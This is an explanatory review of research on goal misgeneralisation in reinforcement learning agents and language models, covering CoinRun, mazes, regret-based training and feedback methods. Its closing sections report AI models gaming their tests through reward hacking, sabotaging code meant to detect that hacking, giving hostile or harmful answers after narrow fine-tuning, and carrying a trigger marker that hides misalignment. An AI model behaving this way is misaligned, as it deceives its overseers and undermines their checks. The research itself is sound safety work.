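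To check these labels, the researchers changed the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. The agent then died by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. But the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died by hitting them in 32.2% of levels.

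Hilton and colleagues found such features only in agents trained on many levels, so they proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if and only if its training is varied enough in the relevant respect. A network that can memorise its levels can do well without a general buzzsaw detector. The agent they trained on 100 levels relied on irrelevant background objects, and its critic seemed to have memorised how long each level would take.

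They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretable features and good performance on new levels appeared at about the same number of training levels. But the judgements of interpretability were subjective, and the two researchers who made them often differed widely. For one agent with 100 training levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

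Even a clear coin feature would not show that an agent has learned to pursue coins. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary CoinRun level. Suppose the network's prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give nearly the same prediction in training, so the size of the coin's contribution is partly arbitrary. The attributions also explain the critic's predictions, not the actor's choice of actions, and Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the actor can learn different proxies.

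The diversity hypothesis may explain why this ambiguity remains after training on so many levels. CoinRun varies the layout of the obstacles but always puts the coin at the end of the level, so training encourages the network to develop general obstacle detectors but not to represent the coin separately from its usual surroundings. In one case, the critic's prediction rose from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

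Mini and colleagues avoided the problem of interpreting the critic by changing the network's activity and watching how the policy responded. They edited the features that tracked the cheese. They also recorded one layer's activity at the start of a maze with cheese and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the layer's activity during play, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often behaved as if the cheese were not there. They made a second vector for the top-right corner by comparing two versions of a maze, one of which extended further up. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner.

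The two edits also worked when combined, which supports the view that the agent had separate tendencies to seek the cheese and the corner. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. The vectors therefore do not simply set the strength of each goal.

The search was also incomplete. Editing all 11 cheese-tracking features redirected the agent only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either. As with the buzzsaws in CoinRun, the network must have had other ways to detect the object. So although changing behaviour by editing a feature is good evidence that the feature matters, failing to find a feature for a goal is only weak evidence that the agent lacks that goal.

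### Policies that people can read

Some policies, such as decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the agent's observations to choose an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains such a tree with PPO and uses a neural network as the critic.

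One of its tests was DistShift, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places during training. The tree solved the task, but reading it showed that it had essentially learned to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. These rules led to the goal only because of where the goal happened to be.

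The researchers could therefore predict that the agent would fail if the layout changed. When they moved the goal or the lava, it got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but the failure was harder to predict from their weights. An agent with a new tree, trained with random positions, recognised the goal and walked into it.

The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by the definitions of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, it looks more like a loss of capability, since a stuck agent is not competently pursuing any goal. The example still shows that reading a policy can reveal a faulty rule before any test does.

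This works only if the tree is the policy that acts. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but the copy may behave differently. On a pendulum swing-up task, the network's average return was −191, while two imitation trees scored −1,251 and −854. Reading either tree would have given a misleading account of the network. SYMPOL's tree, which was trained directly, scored −323.

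Readable policies can also be less capable. On a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's average return was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Its trees had about 50 nodes on average, but harder tasks may need much larger ones. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) explains that the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, which makes trees more than ten levels deep difficult to train. The memory needed also grows with the number of inputs. A CoinRun screen contains 12,288 numbers, and no single number shows whether there is a coin, so a tree that tests one number at a time would probably be too large for anyone to read.

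## Can training make agents learn the intended goal?

If the cheese is in the top-left corner of every training maze, training rewards a mouse equally for seeking the cheese and for seeking the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution of levels available for training. Its lemma considers a training method that could produce any agent that plays optimally under those distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a second goal, and pursuing the second goal outside those distributions earns far less intended reward, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the second goal there.

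The lemma does not show that this will happen, or how often, because inductive bias may favour the intended goal. But neither longer training nor a more precise reward on the same levels would determine which goal the agent learns. Designers who don't want to rely on a favourable bias have to train the agent on levels where the goals require different behaviour, or get information about the goal from something other than the reward.

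Extra levels help only if the reward is correct in them. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer is always right about simple code, so judging the code and predicting the engineer's opinion earn the same reward. The two goals differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, but then the labels are wrong and the agent is rewarded for predicting the engineer's opinion. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator.

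### Why a few extra levels may not be enough

Adding even one training level in which pursuing the proxy earns the agent less of the intended reward makes the proxy distinguishable from the intended goal, but the agent might still pursue the proxy. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Their analysis assumes that it finds one whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. In all the other levels, every optimal way to pursue the proxy is also an optimal way to pursue the intended goal, so a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing there. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1. Therefore

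average training return ≥ best possible return − α.

If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, ignoring the intended goal lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may therefore produce a policy that ignores the intended goal.

The loss can be much larger after training. If a share β of the test levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C in each of them, its average test return is more than βC below the best possible. With β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses more than 0.5, at least fifty times what it could lose in training. This is the first of the paper's two main theorems. Like the lemma, it proves that a wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is.

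### Judging a policy by its worst levels

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. An agent's *regret* on a level is the return an optimal policy would have earned there minus the agent's own return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret across levels is as small as possible.

Two hypothetical policies for a mouse show the difference. In training, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. Under the first policy, the mouse always goes to the corner and never finds cheese anywhere else. Under the second, it looks for the cheese but gets lost in 2% of its attempts, regardless of the maze.

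| Policy | Average training return | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training for the highest average return favours the first mouse, while minimax regret favours the second. The largest regret is the same whether the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a hundred or one in a million.

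The theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level. It could then in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that, the policy's average regret is at most ε under any distribution of levels the adversary, a program that chooses training levels, could have selected. The test distribution is one of those, so

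average test return ≥ best possible return − ε.

With ε = 0.01, a mouse that ignores the cheese cannot pass, because an adversary could choose only mazes where the cheese is somewhere the mouse doesn't go. If the adversary falls short of the highest possible regret by δ, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution is within ε of minimising the largest regret.

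The guarantee holds without any knowledge of the proxy, provided that the adversary can produce levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and that the reward is correct in those levels, which fails in the example of the engineer. It also applies only if training succeeds, and getting within 0.01 of the best return may be much harder against an adversary than on a fixed set of levels.

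### How an adversary chooses levels

Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns the search for high-regret levels into a game in which an adversary selects levels and the agent trains on them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that the agent has a minimax regret policy if the adversary tries to maximise the agent's regret and neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

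Researchers originally used this method to make agents more skilful and to help them learn faster. The agent has no regret on a level it has mastered, or on an impossible level, where an optimal policy would also fail. The adversary therefore looks for levels between these extremes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that minimised the agent's return. In most runs on mazes with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored were impossible, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

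One practical method is *prioritised level replay*. In the version Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates at random between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, it samples new levels from the training distribution. The agent plays them without learning, and the adversary estimates its regret on each level and keeps those with the highest estimates.
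2. In a training round, it draws levels from the store, with a preference for high regret. The agent learns from them with PPO, and the adversary updates its estimates.

On average, two search rounds take place for every training round. If the mouse ignores the cheese, a maze with cheese away from the corner has high regret and stays in the store, so the mouse can practise on it many times. Once the mouse learns to solve the maze, the maze's regret falls and another level can replace it.

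This adversary can reuse a rare level but cannot create one. ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. After each training round, it makes 12 random changes to each level the agent has just practised on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates regret on the altered levels and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so editing could produce many variations of a distinguishing level only after ACCEL had already found one.

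Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return, and that is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two solutions. One used the highest return the agent had earned on the level. The other used a separate program to calculate the true maximum, for example by finding the shortest path to the cheese. This calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most tasks people care about.

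### Testing regret-based training in mazes

The researchers built three tasks, modelled on Langosco and colleagues' mazes, on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is normally in the top-left corner. In distinguishing levels it can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish normally share a square. In distinguishing levels they are apart, and reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese earns reward.
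- **Keys and chests.** Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Only opening chests earns reward.

Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Agents trained for 200 million steps (400 million for keys and chests) and were then tested only on distinguishing levels.

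With domain randomisation, agents in the corner and key tasks kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to stop this. Agents trained with smaller shares did well on ordinary levels and skilfully pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so a general loss of skill did not cause their low returns there.

In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, including one in 100,000. Prioritised level replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust regret-based method. In most cases, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the training distribution, as the theory predicts.

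These adversaries had nothing to select when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese anywhere or to change which objects were scarce, and this version succeeded even in that case. This does not contradict Friedl and colleagues' lemma, because the edits added distinguishing levels.

The researchers tested one agent from each training set-up in the corner task with the cheese in 122 different positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Better adversaries generally produced agents that could reach the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents still did consistently poorly in certain positions, which an average over random mazes can hide.

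Regret-based training also took about twice as long to run, because the agent does not learn during search rounds. In the dish task, the researchers trained agents with domain randomisation for longer to see if it would catch up. When one level in a thousand was distinguishing, it gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When these levels were rarer, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million, so the extra computing time does not explain the whole advantage.

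### Is there a safe share of distinguishing levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that placing coins randomly in 2% of levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment. This somewhat overstates the result, since the agents still missed some coins. The experiment also tested no share between 0% and 2%, so it does not show where the problem begins.

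The thresholds were about 10% and 1% in the new tasks, so no single percentage is safe everywhere. Even within one task, the threshold depends on what the agent sees. The researchers included the dish in six layers of the agent's observation and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When each appeared in one layer, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust at small percentages. Repeating the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

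The kind of distinguishing level matters too. In another version of the corner task, the rare levels placed the cheese within a limited region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly for every region size. The regret-based methods selected the rare levels more often, which sometimes produced agents that found cheese throughout the maze.

If designers knew about the proxy and could generate levels at will, they could separate it from the goal in 10% of the training levels. Regret-based training is more useful when nobody knows which features coincide with the goal, but a simulator or level editor can still generate levels that separate them.

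### When regret is a poor guide

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels contain few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9, but the agent earns 1 and has never earned more. Its true regret is 1.9, but its estimated regret is zero. The adversary therefore concentrates on other levels, even though the agent could still improve on this one.

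ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made this worse, since prioritised level replay with the same estimate was less affected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that minimax regret should become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or creating revealing levels. The result in keys and chests shows that a more flexible search helps only if the adversary can also estimate accurately how well the agent could have done.

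Another difficulty arises when the agent cannot see everything it needs. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze where the goal is in one of the two arms, but the agent cannot see which. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. A policy designed for one particular maze would earn 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. The agent must also learn ordinary mazes, where reaching a visible goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Its regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes and the agent may never learn the ordinary ones.

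This also weakens the protection against wrong goals. An agent could ignore the intended goal in every ordinary maze without increasing its largest regret, which is already 1 in the T-mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this in a version of their theorem for partly hidden levels, where the guarantee loosens by the difference between the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve and the lowest regret any policy can achieve on the test levels. Their experiments did not test this, because the agents could see the whole maze.

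Beukman and colleagues propose playing the game in stages. After the first stage, the agent keeps its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels already selected. The adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent learns how to act in situations where its behaviour is not yet fixed. Each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and cannot increase the largest regret on the remaining levels. In settings with a lot of unavoidable regret, an algorithm based on this idea significantly outperformed standard regret-based training. Running it until every level is covered is impractical in a large environment, so a real system would have to stop earlier.

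### Letting a person choose between possible rewards

Regret-based methods need a correct reward in distinguishing levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to do without one in *CoinRun*. Their method, ACE, assumes that the agent can visit levels where the coin has moved but receives no reward there.

The agent first trained with reward in ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and recorded the screens from the first 50 steps of each. A proprietary algorithm compared these screens with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

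The agent could pursue the average of the two, which the researchers call the prudent approach. Alternatively, a person could look at one typical high-scoring screen for each candidate and pick the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
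|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose one | 71.70% |

The standard agent scored 3.63 percentage points above the random policy, which hits many coins by accident, and the agent with human help scored 16.20 points above it. In one example, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall at the end.

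Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The result shows that a single human choice can supply information that the training reward lacked. The method works only if the correct goal is among the candidates and the person can recognise it from a picture. Two screens can show the difference between "get the coin" and "reach the wall", but goals that differ only over a long sequence of actions would be much harder to show this way. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check why it found the right pair.

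### Using feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the person with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They trained a mouse in Procgen's Maze with the cheese inside a region at the top right, and varied the region's size. After two thirds of the 75 million training steps, they paused training and gave the language model a description of the task and examples of the mouse's behaviour. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the mouse might be learning to seek the cheese's location instead of the cheese.

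The researchers then placed the cheese at random in new mazes and recorded 158 attempts by the mouse, without training it in those mazes. They had GPT-4 choose between the attempts in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to choose whichever attempt came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

They used these preferences to train a reward model, a network that gives each step of an attempt a score. If the scores add up to A for one attempt and B for the other, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

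e^A / (e^A + e^B).

Training adjusts the scores to match GPT-4's answers. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes, with this model providing the reward.

For seven region sizes, it did better on randomly placed cheese than a mouse that kept the game's own reward, and for three it did about the same. The largest gain was for region size 4. Region size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, showed no gain, as expected from the ambiguity lemma.

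The method therefore needs some variety in the training levels and a way to create more varied levels in which to observe the agent. It can work without the true reward in those new levels, provided the language model's preferences match the designers'. This condition was fairly easy to meet in this task, because the prompt explained what the researchers wanted and success was simple to describe. GPT-4 could not solve the mazes itself, so the experiment gives some evidence that a supervisor can help without being good at the task.

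### Asking for help in unfamiliar levels

If designers have no levels before release that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, an agent could still ask for help when it meets such a level later. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent trained with coins at the end of the level, and a second, the mentor, trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help during a test, the mentor chose its next action.

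At first, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability compared with training. This always worked better than getting no help, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall at the end. It seldom asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, where it could be confident about how to run past the coin even though doing so was a mistake.

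The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a network that learns what ordinary training data look like and flags anything unusual. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw screen, where the coin takes up very few pixels. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the best detector and significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could often steer the agent before it passed the coin.

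Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a request strategy could be by training two programs directly on levels with moved coins. The programs decided when the mentor should take over, and both did far better than random requests. The program that received the screen image requested help in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and in none without one. The program that received only the agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It seemed to have learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay.

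Trinh and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. They examined only features from near the end of the network, while Hilton and colleagues had found coin detectors in an earlier layer of a similar agent. Information about the coin might have been present there and lost before the later layers. Either way, a system that relies on the later features could easily miss the change that matters.

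A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), also found no reliable rule for when an agent should ask for help. It tested 23 methods in 19 environments and penalised the agent for each step of help. Even the most successful methods came first in only three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was among the strongest. In ten environments, a neural network trained on the test levels did substantially better than the simple rules. Under most existing methods, the agent asks for help whenever one measure of confidence or unfamiliarity crosses a threshold, which seems too crude.

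These results are weaker evidence about wrong goals than the moved-coin experiment. Danesh and colleagues show examples with larger mazes, harder CoinRun levels and blocks in different colours, which all mainly test an agent's skills. Their experts also always knew how to do the new task, and the penalty for asking them never changed.

Under some conditions, asking for help provably works. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for an agent that keeps learning in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in its first million (0.1%).

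The proof requires the agent to transfer what it learns between similar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) explicitly assumes that if the mentor says an action is safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. Whether this holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. If the agent's features leave out the coin, a level with a coin in the middle looks to it much like one without a coin, although the right action may be different.

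## Do the findings carry over to language models trained with reinforcement learning?

The agents in the game experiments learned a single task, usually from a correct reward, whereas large language models learn in several stages and their rewards are often flawed. Shah and colleagues included two language models among their 2022 examples of goal misgeneralisation, but only one is a clear case.

### A needless question and a harmful answer

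The clear case involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten sample conversations in which a computer works out expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user for two values before answering. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied, it answered 8.

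Gopher could do the arithmetic, and its prompt said to give the result once the value of every variable was known. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which fits all ten examples in the prompt as well as the intended goal does. Nobody changed the network's weights, so this case involves no reinforcement learning. It shows that examples in a prompt can leave a goal as ambiguous as rewards can.

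InstructGPT is the doubtful case. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning its GPT-3 model on people's preferences between answers, and wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, whereas GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same sort. Shah and colleagues speculate that few of the questions in fine-tuning were harmful, so a model that aimed only to give informative answers would have earned as much reward as one with the intended goal.

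However, OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first. The raters may have preferred the advice on shoplifting, in which case training rewarded the model for giving it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues therefore call the model's behaviour only a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

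### Several stages and several possible causes

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. They usually follow this with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or a whole answer. The reward comes from a program that checks the answer, or from a second network trained to predict how people would rate it.

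Each stage can introduce an unwanted goal. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that mislead people, lists imitation of training data, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as separate sources of deceptive tendencies. Any of the three could explain the shoplifting advice. The pretraining documents may have contained similar advice, the raters may have rewarded it, or the model may have kept its habit of being informative when asked questions that its fine-tuning had not covered. By contrast, a CoinRun agent starts with no habits, and researchers can read its reward function in a few lines of code.

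The order of the training stages may also matter, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept goals from early training after the reward changed. No experiment has shown that their model of this effect also describes language models.

Language models also have an advantage over game agents because people can tell them the goal in words. This makes it easier to test a model's capabilities under Shah and colleagues' definition, which allows tuning by changing the prompt.

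### Do skills transfer better with reinforcement learning?

Some work on language models studies only skills, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change.

In the first task, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the current rule. In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. The directions were compass directions, such as "north", in training and relative ones, such as "left", in the test.

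The reinforcement learning used PPO and started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. A program checked each answer and returned a reward and a comment, and the model could then try again with its earlier attempts in view. The table shows the percentage of hands solved for the cards and the percentage of correct individual steps for navigation, both under the rules that the model had not trained on.

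| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved the results in all four tests, and supervised fine-tuning made them worse. The navigation score may have collapsed because the fine-tuned model had learned to answer only with compass directions. Such a model would get nearly every step wrong when the permitted answers are "left" and "right", even if it could still find the route. The scores don't show whether the model had lost the ability to navigate or was competently following the old rule.

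The gains from reinforcement learning were also modest in the card game, where the model still failed on about 85% of hands. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not replace supervised fine-tuning altogether, because the model first needed some supervised fine-tuning to produce answers in a stable format.

Several groups have reported similar comparisons. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models already fine-tuned on DNA, RNA or protein tasks. Results improved in the training domain and even more outside it, and most of the improvement came in the first few passes through the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts and found that reinforcement learning kept them from copying the combinations most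 frequent in training.

For models that control robots, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the following approximate success rates from an earlier study by Liu and colleagues:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Out of distribution | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78% | 55% | 23 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 75% | 19 points |

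Reinforcement learning scored 20 points higher than supervised training in unfamiliar conditions and 16 points higher in familiar ones. Most of its advantage therefore appeared in both conditions, and its drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar conditions was only 4 points smaller. When the 2026 researchers repeated the training, their supervised model did better than the published one but still clearly worse than reinforcement learning in both conditions.

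### Is supervised fine-tuning the problem?

Researchers disagree about what causes the difference. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for the cause in the model's internal features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly produced highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller, more gradual changes to the original model's features. The paper then identified a small set of features that seemed to control transfer between tasks. Disabling them made the model trained with reinforcement learning perform worse, and amplifying them in the original model improved its results on unfamiliar tasks. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

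*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead attributes the gap in generalisation to the training data, and proposes filtering the examples used in supervised fine-tuning to close it.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, question whether supervised fine-tuning generally fails to transfer. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long worked solution that included the reasoning, false starts and checks. After one pass through the data, their main model was much better at mathematics, but its results in other subjects had improved little or had fallen. Researchers usually take this pattern as evidence of memorisation. After eight passes, most of the results that had fallen were above their original level.

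The table shows the final results for this model, Qwen3-14B, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, final summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| An arithmetic game, full reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Even training on reasoning from a simple arithmetic game improved the model's results in programming and science. Ren and colleagues think the improvement comes from learning procedures such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their substance. Training on low-quality solutions also made results worse.

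These experiments show that a failure to transfer can result from stopping training early, using poor data or starting with a weak model. They did not compare their method with reinforcement learning, so they do not show that the two are equally good. Chu and colleagues trained their models without long worked reasoning, so their comparison may not hold for models trained with it.

Ren and colleagues also found that the models became less safe as their reasoning improved. They complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes". Safety declined much more when the training data included the full reasoning than when it contained only summaries. Persisting until a problem is solved is useful in mathematics, but the same habit could help a model find a way around a reason to refuse.

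### How reward hacking spreads

Ren and colleagues' models became less safe after training on harmless material. Other researchers have trained models on bad behaviour to see how far it would generalise. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (November 2025). They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its reward is calculated.

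Researchers first gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models and that were known to be open to such hacks. As expected, the model learned to cheat. In one hack, the program exits early with a signal that the test software reads as success, so the model earns full reward without solving the task.

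The model also began to misbehave in ways that this training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and wrote about harmful goals in its reasoning. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

The experiment combines reward misspecification with an unexpected generalisation from it, so it is not a pure case of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was faulty because the designers wanted working programs but rewarded anything that passed the tests. That fault explains the cheating at programming but not the sabotage, which was not rewarded in training.

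As one remedy, the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded behaviour was the same with or without this permission, so the difference must lie in how the model generalised from it. Cheating is much more compatible with being a cooperative assistant when the designers allow it. As with the coin and the end of the level, the reward alone did not determine what the model learned.

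### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Bad conduct can spread in this way without reinforcement learning. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant is asked for code and writes a program with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humanity. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

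In a control experiment, the programs contained the same security holes, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples showed almost no such effect, so the context again changed what the model learned from the same behaviour.

The CoinRun agents learned from correct feedback that fitted two goals, whereas the training examples behind emergent misalignment showed the model doing something harmful. Calling emergent misalignment a case of goal misgeneralisation would therefore stretch the term. In both cases, though, a narrow set of training situations influenced behaviour in many others, in a direction that the training data did not determine.

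Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about half the time when the marker was present, and almost never when it was absent. Someone who did not know about the marker would have judged the model safe. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues published further work on misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

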